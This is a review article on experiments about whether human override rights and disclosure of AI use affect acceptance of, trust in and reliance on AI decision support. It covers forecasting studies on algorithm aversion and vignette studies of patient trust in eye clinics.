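# Override rights and disclosure rules in experiments on the acceptance of AI decision support

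## What the studies measure and how

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation to a person, such as a doctor, teacher or manager, who makes the decision. Two safeguards often come up in the debate about such software. A human should be able to override it, and the people it affects should know that it was used. Psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have tested whether these safeguards also make people more willing to accept AI advice. Their results are hard to compare, largely because "override", "disclosure" and "acceptance" mean different things in different experiments.

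*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) bases its scenarios on consultations such as a routine eye check for a patient with diabetes. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, so the physician photographs the back of each eye and looks for bleeding. An AI program examines the same photographs. It may only highlight suspicious spots, or it may also propose a diagnosis. The physician then tells the patient what she has found and what to do about it. Almost every distinction in the field appears in this example.

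### Acceptability, trust, uptake and reliance

Acceptability is how willing people say they are to see AI used in a described way. A researcher describes the eye clinic and asks for a rating, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The idea is older than the AI studies. *Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2017) set out a framework that covers both anticipated acceptability, before a person encounters the treatment, and experienced acceptability, afterwards. A study that only describes an AI tool can measure only the anticipated kind. *Acceptability of a community health worker-led health literacy intervention on lifestyle modification*, a study from Zimbabwe that applied the framework, lists its seven components. Two of these, perceived effectiveness (whether the intervention seems likely to work) and ethicality (whether it fits a person's values), matter a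 good deal for AI. A patient could rate the eye program as highly effective and still object to it.

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI that explains its output, takes this definition from Lee and See, who distinguish trust from behaviour. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but the questions are not always about trust in the software. Schaffernak and colleagues, for example, asked participants how much they trusted the medical decision, how trustworthy the medical provider seemed and how likely they were to follow the advice. The last question measures an intention, which *User Acceptability and Adoption of AI-Generated Lifestyle Intervention Recommendations*, a review of AI health advice, classifies as adoption rather than acceptability.

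Uptake is the share of people who use the AI when its use is optional. If a clinic lets its twelve physicians decide whether to open the program, and nine open it, uptake is 75 per cent. If the clinic makes the program compulsory, researchers can no longer tell from the number of users whether the physicians want to use it.

Reliance is how closely a person's final decision follows the AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

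weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the program's. If a physician first puts the risk of serious disease at 20 per cent, a program estimates 40, and she settles on 25, she has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and a value of 1 means she adopted the program's. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often the final decision matches the AI's advice, or how often people change their decision after seeing it.

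These four quantities can move separately. If the clinic hands out a leaflet about the program's testing, acceptability may rise because patients rate the program's use more favourably, while reliance stays flat because physicians read photographs as before. If the clinic installs a faster version, more physicians may open it without changing their diagnoses any more often, so only uptake rises. Reliance can even rise without trust, as when a physician with a full waiting room follows a program she doubts because she has no time to check it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust".

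Relying more on a program does not always improve decisions. In a hypothetical test, a physician and a program each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 photographs. The physician alone gets 80 right and the program gets 90 right. They disagree on 20 photographs, of which the program is right about 15 and the physician about 5. If she defers to the program every time, she agrees with it on all 100 and gets 90 right. If she defers only on the 15 disagreements where it is right, she agrees with it on 95 and gets 95 right. A measure of agreement would score the first result higher, even though it includes twice as many mistakes.

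Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that try to avoid this problem. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Two finer measures, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, cover cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. The physician who always adopts the AI's answer scores 15 out of 15 on relative AI reliance and 0 out of 5 on relative self-reliance.

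Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm known to be imperfect, although it outperforms the human alternative. A physician shows it if she stops using a program after seeing it miss one haemorrhage, even though it misses fewer than she does. If she reads the photographs better than the program does, not using it is good judgement and doesn't count as algorithm aversion.

Automation bias is following automated advice when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a physician acts on a wrong output, for example by diagnosing disease in an eye that looks healthy in the photograph. In an omission error, she overlooks a problem such as bleeding because the program raised no alarm. An override right might make a reluctant physician more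 willing to use the program, but it protects the patient from a wrong output only if the physician notices the error and acts on it.

### What "override" can mean

Broadly, override is the power to change or reject the AI's output before it takes effect. Experiments implement this power in quite different ways.

One form of override right lets the person adjust a number. For example, if the AI estimates a 40 per cent risk and the physician enters 35, the clinic acts on 35. The experimenter can allow any adjustment or cap it at a few percentage points. Either way, people usually start from the AI's figure, so they can adjust it constantly and still rely heavily on the AI.

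A user who rejects a recommendation rejects all of it, as when a program recommends sending a patient to a surgeon and the physician declines. Lawmakers tend to have this power in mind. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to choose not to use the system in a given situation and to halt it, for example with a stop button. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, so the drafters evidently did not expect the power to reject output to be enough on its own.

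Patients encounter the right to override as the "final say", meaning that a clinician rather than the AI makes the decision. They are told that "the doctor makes the final diagnosis" but cannot see whether the doctor ever disagrees with the program. A physician who has approved every output for a year still has the final say. Studies of the final say therefore test how people respond to a description of the clinician's authority, not how the clinician uses it.

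Studies also differ in when the physician sees the program's diagnosis. She can study the photographs and commit to her own diagnosis first, or she can see the photographs and the program's diagnosis together. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, calls these patterns AI-follow and AI-first assistance, respectively. The physician can reject the output under either pattern, but judging first gives her an opinion of her own to compare with the AI's.

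Having participants judge first also gives researchers the initial answer they need to measure a switch. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. The broader review of 105 articles counted AI-first assistance, where the AI's answer is shown from the start, 67 times and AI-follow assistance, where it comes after the person's own judgment, 28 times. So the experiments with the most careful measures of reliance mostly study people who have already formed a judgment, which may not match a busy clinic where the program's answer is on the screen from the start.

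Published descriptions often leave unclear how the human and the AI worked together, because a phrase like "a clinician was involved" can cover several arrangements. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) had two human reviewers and six language models classify the registry records of 15 trials. Agreement was lowest on whether humans made a judgment before seeing the AI's output and on whether they only supervised an AI that acted on its own.

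### What "disclosure" can mean

Disclosure of AI use means telling the affected person that AI took part in a decision or message. At the eye clinic, the physician could tell the patient that a computer program helped to read the scan. Disclosure of system facts means telling people about the AI itself, such as its accuracy, training data, approval or reasoning. The physician could disclose either without saying much about the other. She could mention the program without giving its error rate, or display its approval certificate without saying whether she used it for that patient.

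Disclosing facts about an AI system and disclosing that AI was involved tend to have different audiences. Clinicians normally know that they are using AI, so experiments on them vary what they are told about the system. For example, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, planned a study in which every physician reads about an AI tool and is randomly assigned a description with more or less information about it. Experiments on patients may instead test the effect of telling them that AI was involved at all.

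In patient experiments, participants can react to AI only if the scenario mentions it. Comparing a physician who uses AI with one who does not therefore also means comparing disclosed AI with no AI, and a drop in trust could come from the software or from its disclosure. To study disclosure on its own, an experimenter has to hold the use of AI constant and vary who reveals it, when, or under what rule.

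The disclosure rule matters because voluntary and required disclosure give the patient different information. When a physician chooses to mention the program, the patient may take this as a sign of candour, or perhaps of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Where there is a disclosure norm (a law, policy or shared expectation that AI use be disclosed) and physicians follow it, the patient learns little about the individual physician from the same statement. Support for the norm is a separate measure, because a person could want a law that makes physicians disclose AI use and still think less of a physician who complies.

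### Who takes part

Much of the research concerns people who use AI advice on their own behalf. They forecast a price or classify an image, see what the AI suggests, and are scored on the result. Most are not experts; 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or online workers. Clinicians use the advice on someone else's behalf. Their training lets them spot some errors, and they are professionally responsible for the outcome. Patients affected by a clinician's use of AI don't use the program themselves, so strictly speaking they have no uptake or reliance to measure. Researchers can instead record acceptability, trust, and whether patients would follow the physician's advice.

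An override right means different things to forecasters, clinicians and patients. Forecasters hold it themselves and can enjoy the control, clinicians hold it as a duty to another person, and patients only hear that someone else has it. If forecasters like adjusting an algorithm's numbers, that is weak evidence about how patients feel when a physician can do the same.

### Three kinds of experiment

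In a vignette experiment, people judge a written scenario whose details vary at random. One group might read that the physician examined the retinal photographs before opening the program, and another that she looked at both together, with every other word the same. Participants then rate their trust or say what they would do. Those who imagine being the patient are called analogue patients. Because the versions are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups' ratings comes from the changed detail. Some researchers give each participant several vignettes to see how one person's judgement shifts between cases, and Kim and colleagues designed a survey that randomises each physician afresh at three stages. The method suits questions that would be impractical or unethical to test on real patients. However, Hillen, Visser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development of GROVE*,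 a reporting guideline for these studies, that the ratings stand in for what a patient might feel or do, and that how well they do so is a separate question.

A conjoint experiment, or discrete choice experiment, asks people to choose between options with several randomly varied features. A participant might see two eye clinics side by side. In one, the program detects 95 per cent of cases and acts alone; in the other, it detects 90 per cent and a physician has the final say. The next pair combines accuracy, final say, disclosure and waiting time differently. Researchers record only the choices and use them to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an option. If a physician's final say raises an option's appeal as much as six extra percentage points of accuracy do, then people on average would give up six points to keep it. This estimate depends on the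 values offered. If accuracy had ranged from 60 to 95 per cent instead of 90 to 95, participants might have weighed it differently. An average can also hide a split between people who care only about accuracy and people who insist on a human. Patients rarely get to compare clinics feature by feature, so the method shows what people value when someone lays the features out for them.

In an incentivised experiment, participants' pay depends on how good their decisions are. The experimenter might randomise whether people can adjust the AI's forecast, or whether they see its past errors, and then record who chooses to use it, how far they move towards its advice and how accurate they end up. This design suits the study of uptake and reliance because participants lose money when they ignore good advice. The sums are small. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of 97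 papers on crowd workers who make decisions with AI, describes one scheme that paid a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65 per cent, and another that added 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. Only 52 of the papers mentioned a bonus, and some of those bonuses rewarded luck or mere completion, so many experiments on AI advice are not incentivised in this sense. Where pay does track performance, the experiments show that people will act on their preferences even when doing so lowers their pay. They cannot reproduce the position of a physician whose mistake may blind a patient. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the payments had affected their results.

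## Letting users change an algorithm's forecast

Much of the case that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can override it goes back to three incentivised experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which later authors usually cite by its 2018 date in *Management Science*. The same researchers had earlier found that most people would use an algorithm whose performance they had not seen, but that many rejected it once they saw it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Since every forecasting algorithm makes mistakes, the new experiments tested whether people would accept an imperfect one if they could change its forecasts when they thought it was wrong.

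### Three experiments with exam scores

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast how 20 real American high-school students had done on a standardised mathematics test. They gave each forecast as a percentile, so a forecast of 70 meant the student had done better than 70 per cent of test-takers. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students used the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their own average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles of error.

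Three of the four groups had to choose, before seeing any of the model's forecasts, whether to use the model or rely on their own judgement for all 20 students. When they could not change its forecasts, 32 per cent chose the model. That share was 76 per cent when they could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a similar 73 per cent when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. Participants in the fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and entered whatever number they liked.

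People who could not change the model made larger errors and earned smaller bonuses than every other group. They were no worse at forecasting, but more of them worked without the model, and people who did that made most of the very large errors.

Study 2 tested how much control over the forecasts people need before they will use the model. The researchers recruited 816 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them the same task with a smaller bonus of up to 50 cents. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it. That share was 71 per cent when people could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or up to 5, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. The differences between the three limits could easily have arisen by chance. On average, people changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by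 1.33 percentiles when the limit was 2 and by 5 when it was 10.

In both studies, people made their choice before they had used the model or seen how it performed. Study 3, with 818 online participants, looked at what happens afterwards. Everyone had to use the model for a first round of 10 forecasts. Half the participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and those with a 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with none. The groups differed much less, and not significantly, in their confidence that the process had worked well.

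Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80 per cent of each group chose to use the model in some form, usually with changes. Thirty per cent of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been required to accept its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues take this as a sign that people come to think better of a model they have been able to alter. They also point out a weakness in the comparison. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback on how badly they would have done and may have overrated themselves.

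### Replications and other kinds of control

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the choice experiment with a new task and a new population. Their 280 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from facts such as the temperature, the wind and the time of day. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the model was off by about 80. As in the original, one group could not change the model's predictions, one could shift them by a limited amount (here 50 bicycles), and one saw them and could make any forecast they liked. Only the 180 people in the first two groups chose whether to use the model. Of those who could not change its predictions, 51.1 per cent chose it, against 73.9 per cent of those who could. With groups of about 90, the true difference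 could plausibly be from roughly 9 to 37 percentage points, but the result is close to that of Study 2.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would still need control if they understood the model. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so a simple curve can show, for instance, how predicted rentals rise with temperature. Half the participants in each group saw these curves, which disclosed facts about the system, and half did not.

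Participants chose the model at similar rates whether they saw the curves (63.9 per cent) or not (60.2 per cent). The curves also did not change the effect of adjustability on accuracy. These results are weak evidence that explanations are useless. A rough 95 per cent interval around the 3.7-point difference runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 18. People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, and the researchers calculate that reliably detecting an effect that small would have required nearly 1,300 participants. Participants looked at the curves once, before they knew that they would have to choose, and the curves described the model in general rather than explaining individual predictions.

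In another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared outcome control, which is power over the model's predictions, as in the experiments above, with process control, which is a say in how the model is built. Their results on outcome control only partly confirmed the original finding, and they put some emphasis on how difficult it was to reproduce. They ran their studies on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and their earlier workshop paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, discusses the problems of replicating such work with online crowds. The size of the effect may well depend on who takes part. Even within the original paper, 32 per cent of participants chose to use the unchangeable model in the laboratory, compared with 47 per cent online.

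Cheng and Chouldechova found that one form of process control, choosing the type of algorithm used to train a model, made people more willing to use the model. Choosing which facts the model used did not. Having both outcome and process control was no better than having just one.

Letting people choose the algorithm in advance, instead of changing its individual forecasts, gives them less opportunity to make those forecasts worse. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a paper about business forecasting software, cites earlier studies in which control over the choice and settings of a model increased satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. According to the paper, people do not always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst.

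Adjustability seems to increase trust less than it increases uptake. In the conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) found that the option to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on how much people trusted it. This need not contradict the uptake results, since people can use an aid more without trusting it more.

### When the alternative is another person's forecast

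In all the choice experiments so far, people who turned down the model fell back on their own judgement. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) instead let participants choose, for each forecast, between the model and another person who had done the task earlier. It used the same exam-score task and model, with 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students at ETH Zurich. The researchers selected human forecasts within 2 percentiles of the model's and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to use the chosen source's forecast unchanged, while the other could change it as much as they liked.

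Participants picked the algorithm in 66 per cent of their choices even when they could not change its forecasts, which shows no algorithm aversion. Letting them make changes raised this share by 7 percentage points, much less than the 21 to 44 points in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Bohlen and colleagues.

The design is probably part of the reason. Participants who could change the model's forecasts could also change the other person's. If people simply like being able to adjust whatever they are given, both sources benefit equally, and the choice between them would reveal only an extra preference for adjustable algorithms. A supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that most of the effect comes from the general preference. They offered some people a model and others the forecasts of a previous participant, each as an alternative to their own judgement.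 Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and uptake of the other person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. The two increases did not differ significantly. Override may therefore overcome a general reluctance to hand a decision to anyone or anything else, of which algorithm aversion is one case.

The choice of alternative also explains why the 66 per cent does not refute the earlier work. People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion, whoever it comes from, so someone might prefer a model's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own guess to both.

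A meta-analysis allows a rough comparison between adjustability and other remedies for algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on such remedies and found an overall effect size of 0.23. This is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Percentages can be converted to roughly the same scale by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. On that scale, the effect of adjustability on uptake was about 1 in Study 1, a little over 0.5 in Study 2 and in the bicycle experiment, and about 0.2 in the experiment by Sele and Chugunova. Adjustability therefore looks stronger than the average remedy when the alternative to the algorithm is a person's own judgement, and about average when the alternative is another adviser.

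Capogrosso and colleagues divide the remedies into those that concern the human, the algorithm and the context. Changes to the interaction environment had the largest average effect, at 0.55. That average covers a broad category and should not be quoted as the effect of letting people override an algorithm. The power to change a forecast is a feature of how people interact with a model, but the remedies Capogrosso and colleagues single out as most promising give people no control over the output. Those remedies are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

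### Why override helps accuracy in one experiment and harms it in another

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people predicted more accurately when they could change the model's forecasts, but Sele and Chugunova, using the same task and model, found that people predicted less accurately. In their study, the average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged and 18.0 when they could change it, a small but statistically significant difference.

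Some simple algebra removes most of the puzzle. The average error of a group is a mixture of the errors of people who adopt the model and people who don't:

average error = p × (adopters' error) + (1 − p) × (non-adopters' error)

Here p is uptake, written as a fraction. An override right can raise p, which is good if the model is better than what people would otherwise use. It can also raise the adopters' error, because people sometimes make a good forecast worse. Let M be the model's own error, H the error people make without it, and c the error that their changes add. If the override right raises uptake from p₀ to p₁, then

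change in average error = p₁ × c − (p₁ − p₀) × (H − M)

The product p₁ × c is the harm done by everyone who tinkers with the model's forecasts. The other product is the benefit from people who would have refused an unchangeable model and now use it. Override improves accuracy only if this benefit is larger than the harm. (The formula assumes that the people who are won over would have made the same errors on their own as the people who still refuse.)

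In an invented example, a bakery chain has 100 shop managers who forecast how many loaves they will sell the next day. The chain's model is off by 18 loaves on average, and managers working alone are off by 26. If managers cannot change the model's forecasts, 40 of them use the model, and the average error is 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 26 = 22.8 loaves. If they can, 70 use the model, but their changes raise its error from 18 to 19. The average error still falls to 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 26 = 21.1 loaves, because the gain from more managers using the model outweighs the accuracy lost to their changes.

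Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that managers who reject the model use forecasts from an equally accurate colleague, and that the override right applies to both. The right then raises everyone's error from 18 loaves to 19, whichever source they use. Increasing the model's uptake from 40 managers to 70 or 100 doesn't change the error, because the colleague's forecasts are just as accurate. Ordering every manager to use the model wouldn't change it either.

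With the uptake figures and the one-loaf penalty from the first case, allowing overrides helps the chain only if managers working alone are off by more than about 20.3 loaves. If their error is smaller, the chain gains too little from the managers it wins over to offset the damage done by the rest.

In their experiment, Sele and Chugunova chose human forecasts that were as accurate as the model's, as in the case of the equally good colleague. Higher uptake of the model therefore could not reduce anyone's error, so the only effect left was the harm from people's changes to its forecasts. They note that in practice algorithms often forecast better than people, in which case greater uptake would have some value.

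Study 3 produced both kinds of result. In the first round, when everyone had to use the model, people who could change its forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than people who could not change them. In the second round, when people chose their method, those who used their own forecasts were off by 24.50 percentiles, those who changed the model's forecasts freely by 20.25, those who left them alone by 18.20, and those with a 10-percentile limit on changes by 17.90. Errors were thus about 6 percentiles larger without the model than with its unchanged forecasts, about 2 larger with unlimited changes, and not measurably larger with limited changes. People chose their own groups, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

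The bicycle experiment allows a rougher calculation. The average error was 128.3 bicycles among people who could not change the model's predictions and 109.5 among those who could change them by up to 50. If adopters in the first group had exactly the model's advertised error of 80, the others must have been off by about 179 on average. If non-adopters in the second group did equally badly, its adopters were off by about 85. On those assumptions, changing the model's predictions added about 5 bicycles to the average error, while refusing to use the model added nearly 100, so even a modest rise in uptake would outweigh the error that users' changes introduced.

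Both groups still did worse than they would have if everyone had accepted the model's predictions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, also found that, on average, humans and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. If an organisation knows which is better and can require its use, an override right is hard to justify by accuracy alone. It makes more sense where people are free to ignore the software, as professionals often are.

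Much decision support lets users change a forecast however they like after seeing it. In Study 1, no one with this freedom was off by more than 28 percentiles on average, although some people working without the model were. In the bicycle experiment, users with no limit on their changes had the lowest average error of the three groups, 100.0, but they were not significantly better than the group with the 50-bicycle limit. About a quarter of the limited group had turned the model down and never saw its predictions, while all the users with no limit saw every prediction. Seeing the predictions probably matters more here than whether there is a limit.

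### Do people change the right forecasts?

People's changes can improve the forecast, in which case c, the harm from those changes in the formula, is negative. A shop manager who knows that the street will be closed tomorrow has information the model lacks, and should change its forecast by a lot. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may do harm in such cases. In the bicycle experiment, people had no extra information, but 68 of the 280 participants still beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions.

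Sele and Chugunova found that people were no more likely to step in when the model was badly wrong. Participants who could change its recommendations did so in 63 per cent of cases, but they changed 64 per cent of the more accurate recommendations and only 60 per cent of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off. When they did change one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. They were also more confident in their final answers than people who could change nothing (48 against 41 on a scale of 100), although their answers were less accurate.

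One likely reason participants failed to correct the model's errors is that they saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback during the task. Nothing on the screen would have shown them that a student with a weak profile had done very well on the test. The failure would be more worrying in a task where the evidence of an error is easy to see. Finding out whether clinicians correct wrong advice in such cases requires testing clinicians. Participants also tended not to change very high and very low recommendations, which may be the ones a cautious supervisor would want to check.

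People can also use an override right to reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the American public and a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point used advice when identifying aircraft. The public sample rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1 per cent and the West Point sample at 44.4 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice at a significantly higher rate than they accepted wrong advice. The paper calls these rejections algorithm aversion, but under-reliance is the safer term, since a person may reject a piece of advice without being generally reluctant to use algorithms.

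People seem to support human oversight even when it makes forecasts less accurate. Sele and Chugunova asked their participants whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, and more than 30 per cent chose 100. The researchers cannot tell whether these people were unaware that oversight had made their forecasts worse or thought it worthwhile anyway.

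### Why people want the power to change a forecast

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for avoiding an algorithm. People may believe it performs worse than the alternative, or they may dislike choosing an algorithm however well it performs. This distinction is also useful for overrides. People may want to change a model's forecasts because they believe they can correct its errors, or because they prefer to have some control over the result for its own sake.

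In Study 2 by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust a model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised uptake from 47 to 68 per cent, about as much as a limit of 10 percentiles did. The smaller limit left little room to correct the model's errors, which averaged 17.5 percentiles. Someone who moved every forecast by the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced the average error only to 15.5. Since the bonus changed in steps of 5 percentiles, that person would typically have earned no more money. The study is therefore the best evidence against the researchers' initial idea that people value adjustments as a way to correct errors. They conclude that people want some control over a forecast but do not much mind if that control is slight.

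The conclusion is reasonable but goes a little beyond the data. Participants may never have worked out how little a 2-percentile change could achieve. The limits ran only from 2 to 10 percentiles, and the researchers say that uptake might have been lower with a limit of 1 or higher with a limit of 20. If people valued control above all, it is also odd that 30 per cent of those who had it in Study 3 then chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged. Perhaps, after having the chance to make changes, they came to believe that there was little to gain from it.

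Cheng and Chouldechova's results also suggest that control matters. People who choose the training algorithm cannot correct individual bad forecasts later, so error correction does not easily explain why that choice helped. Two kinds of control together helped no more than one, which fits the idea that a little control is enough. But choosing the model's inputs, which is also a form of control, had no effect. Either some kinds of control feel more real to people than others, or those who chose an algorithm believed they had chosen a better one.

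Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, cannot explain the higher uptake in Studies 1 and 2, because participants made their choice before seeing any of the model's forecasts. It may explain why they stayed close to those forecasts afterwards. In Study 1, people who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely submitted forecasts that differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average. People in the group that could not change the model also made their own forecasts, without seeing the model's, and these differed by 18.66 percentiles. Sele and Chugunova went further by filling in the recommendation in advance, so that a participant who did nothing would submit it, and participants changed it by 6.9 percentiles on average.

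Users may stay close to a model's forecast because they are anchored to it, or because they sensibly follow a model they think is usually better than they are. Anchoring and good sense lead to different behaviour only when the model is wrong and the user has some way of knowing it, which participants in the exam-score task did not. Source labels did make a difference in that task. When participants changed a recommendation, they moved it less if it came from the algorithm than if it came from a person, although the two numbers were almost the same. Anchoring alone would have affected both equally, so at least some of the closeness reflects what people think of algorithms.

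## Patients' trust when the physician keeps the final decision

Unlike the forecasters, a patient at an eye clinic cannot override the program. She can decline a treatment or ask another doctor, but this only lets her reject the physician's advice, not change the program's output, which she may never see. She usually has to judge the process solely from what the physician tells her. If the physician's final say reassures her, it is probably because she expects the physician to use it well or wants a person who will answer for the result.

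### Two experiments in an imagined eye clinic

Schaffernak and colleagues ran two vignette experiments in Germany in 2025 to find out which details of that process matter to patients. The 489 participants in the first were employees studying part-time at a university. Their average age was 26, and 69 per cent were women. Each imagined being the patient in four consultations: the diabetes screening described earlier, an emergency with a detached retina, a follow-up for glaucoma, and a visit in which the physician used retinal photographs to predict health risks. The researchers set every consultation in an unfamiliar clinic or with an unfamiliar doctor so that participants' feelings about their own doctors would not affect their answers.

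Participants read all four consultations in one of three randomly assigned versions. The physician either examined the photographs without AI, used an AI program that highlighted features in them, or used one that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis for the physician to review. In all three versions, the physician decided on the diagnosis and the advice. Participants never learned what the program had found or whether the physician agreed with it.

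On a 7-point scale, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the program only highlighted features, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The last figure was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly. Ratings of the provider's trustworthiness followed the same pattern (5.33, 5.40 and 4.93). Participants who read about a suggested diagnosis also worried more that the provider would ignore their individual circumstances. This result is less robust because it lost significance when the researchers included the people they had excluded for misremembering which version they read.

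A physician with the final say could thus earn more or less trust depending on what the program gave her. The participants' written comments suggest why. Many feared doctors would rely on the program, and one imagined a stressed doctor passing on its recommendation just to get through the day's work. Several wanted the doctor to state or record a diagnosis before seeing the program's.

The second experiment tested that suggestion with 570 new participants of similar age. The physician now looked at the photographs either together with the program's output or before seeing it. Including the version without AI, there were five groups.

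| What the physician used | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, together with the photographs | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, together with the photographs | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

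When the physician saw the case and the AI's output together, patients' trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighted features. When the physician judged the case first, the gap shrank to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Judging first raised trust by nearly half a point for the suggested diagnosis but changed it by only 0.03 for highlighted features.

An extra look at the photographs increased trust only where the program offered a conclusion that the physician might adopt. This suggests that participants worried about the physician relying on the program's conclusion. If they simply liked a more thorough physician, the extra look should have helped in both cases. They did not object to software as such, since in this experiment they trusted decisions made with highlighted features more than decisions made with no AI.

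The results for willingness to follow the physician's advice are weaker. In the first experiment, willingness did not differ significantly between versions. In the second, participants were less willing to follow a physician who saw the photographs together with a suggested diagnosis than one who saw them together with highlighted features (5.38 against 5.89). The evidence that this gap narrows when the physician judges the photographs first fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

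Patients may care how a physician reached a decision and still follow her advice. The vignettes also made the advice easy to accept, because each consultation ended with a worrying finding that called for action, and a nervous patient might accept treatment as a precaution. Schaffernak and colleagues suspect that the versions would have differed more if the physician had reported good news and recommended doing nothing. They also measured willingness to follow the advice with a single question, and most answers fell near the top of the scale.

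### Independence that the patient can see

The experiments test whether it matters that patients can tell the physician formed her own opinion. They do not test the effect of her power to make the final decision, because she made it in every version.

In these vignettes, a physician who judged first also told the patient her assessment before she consulted the program, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of judging first from the effect of announcing it. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A physician who studies the photographs first without telling the patient may be just as independent but get no credit for it. Some patients may not register that she judged first even when she says so aloud. About 13 per cent of the people who started the second survey were excluded because they could not correctly say whether the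 physician had given her own view first, although including them did not change the pattern.

In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 participants watch a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. The technician worked with reference material only, asked an AI for help, or worked while an AI monitored the whole scan and stepped in if something went wrong. Participants rated the technician's expertise highest under automatic monitoring, so constant supervision by a machine evidently need not make a professional look less capable.

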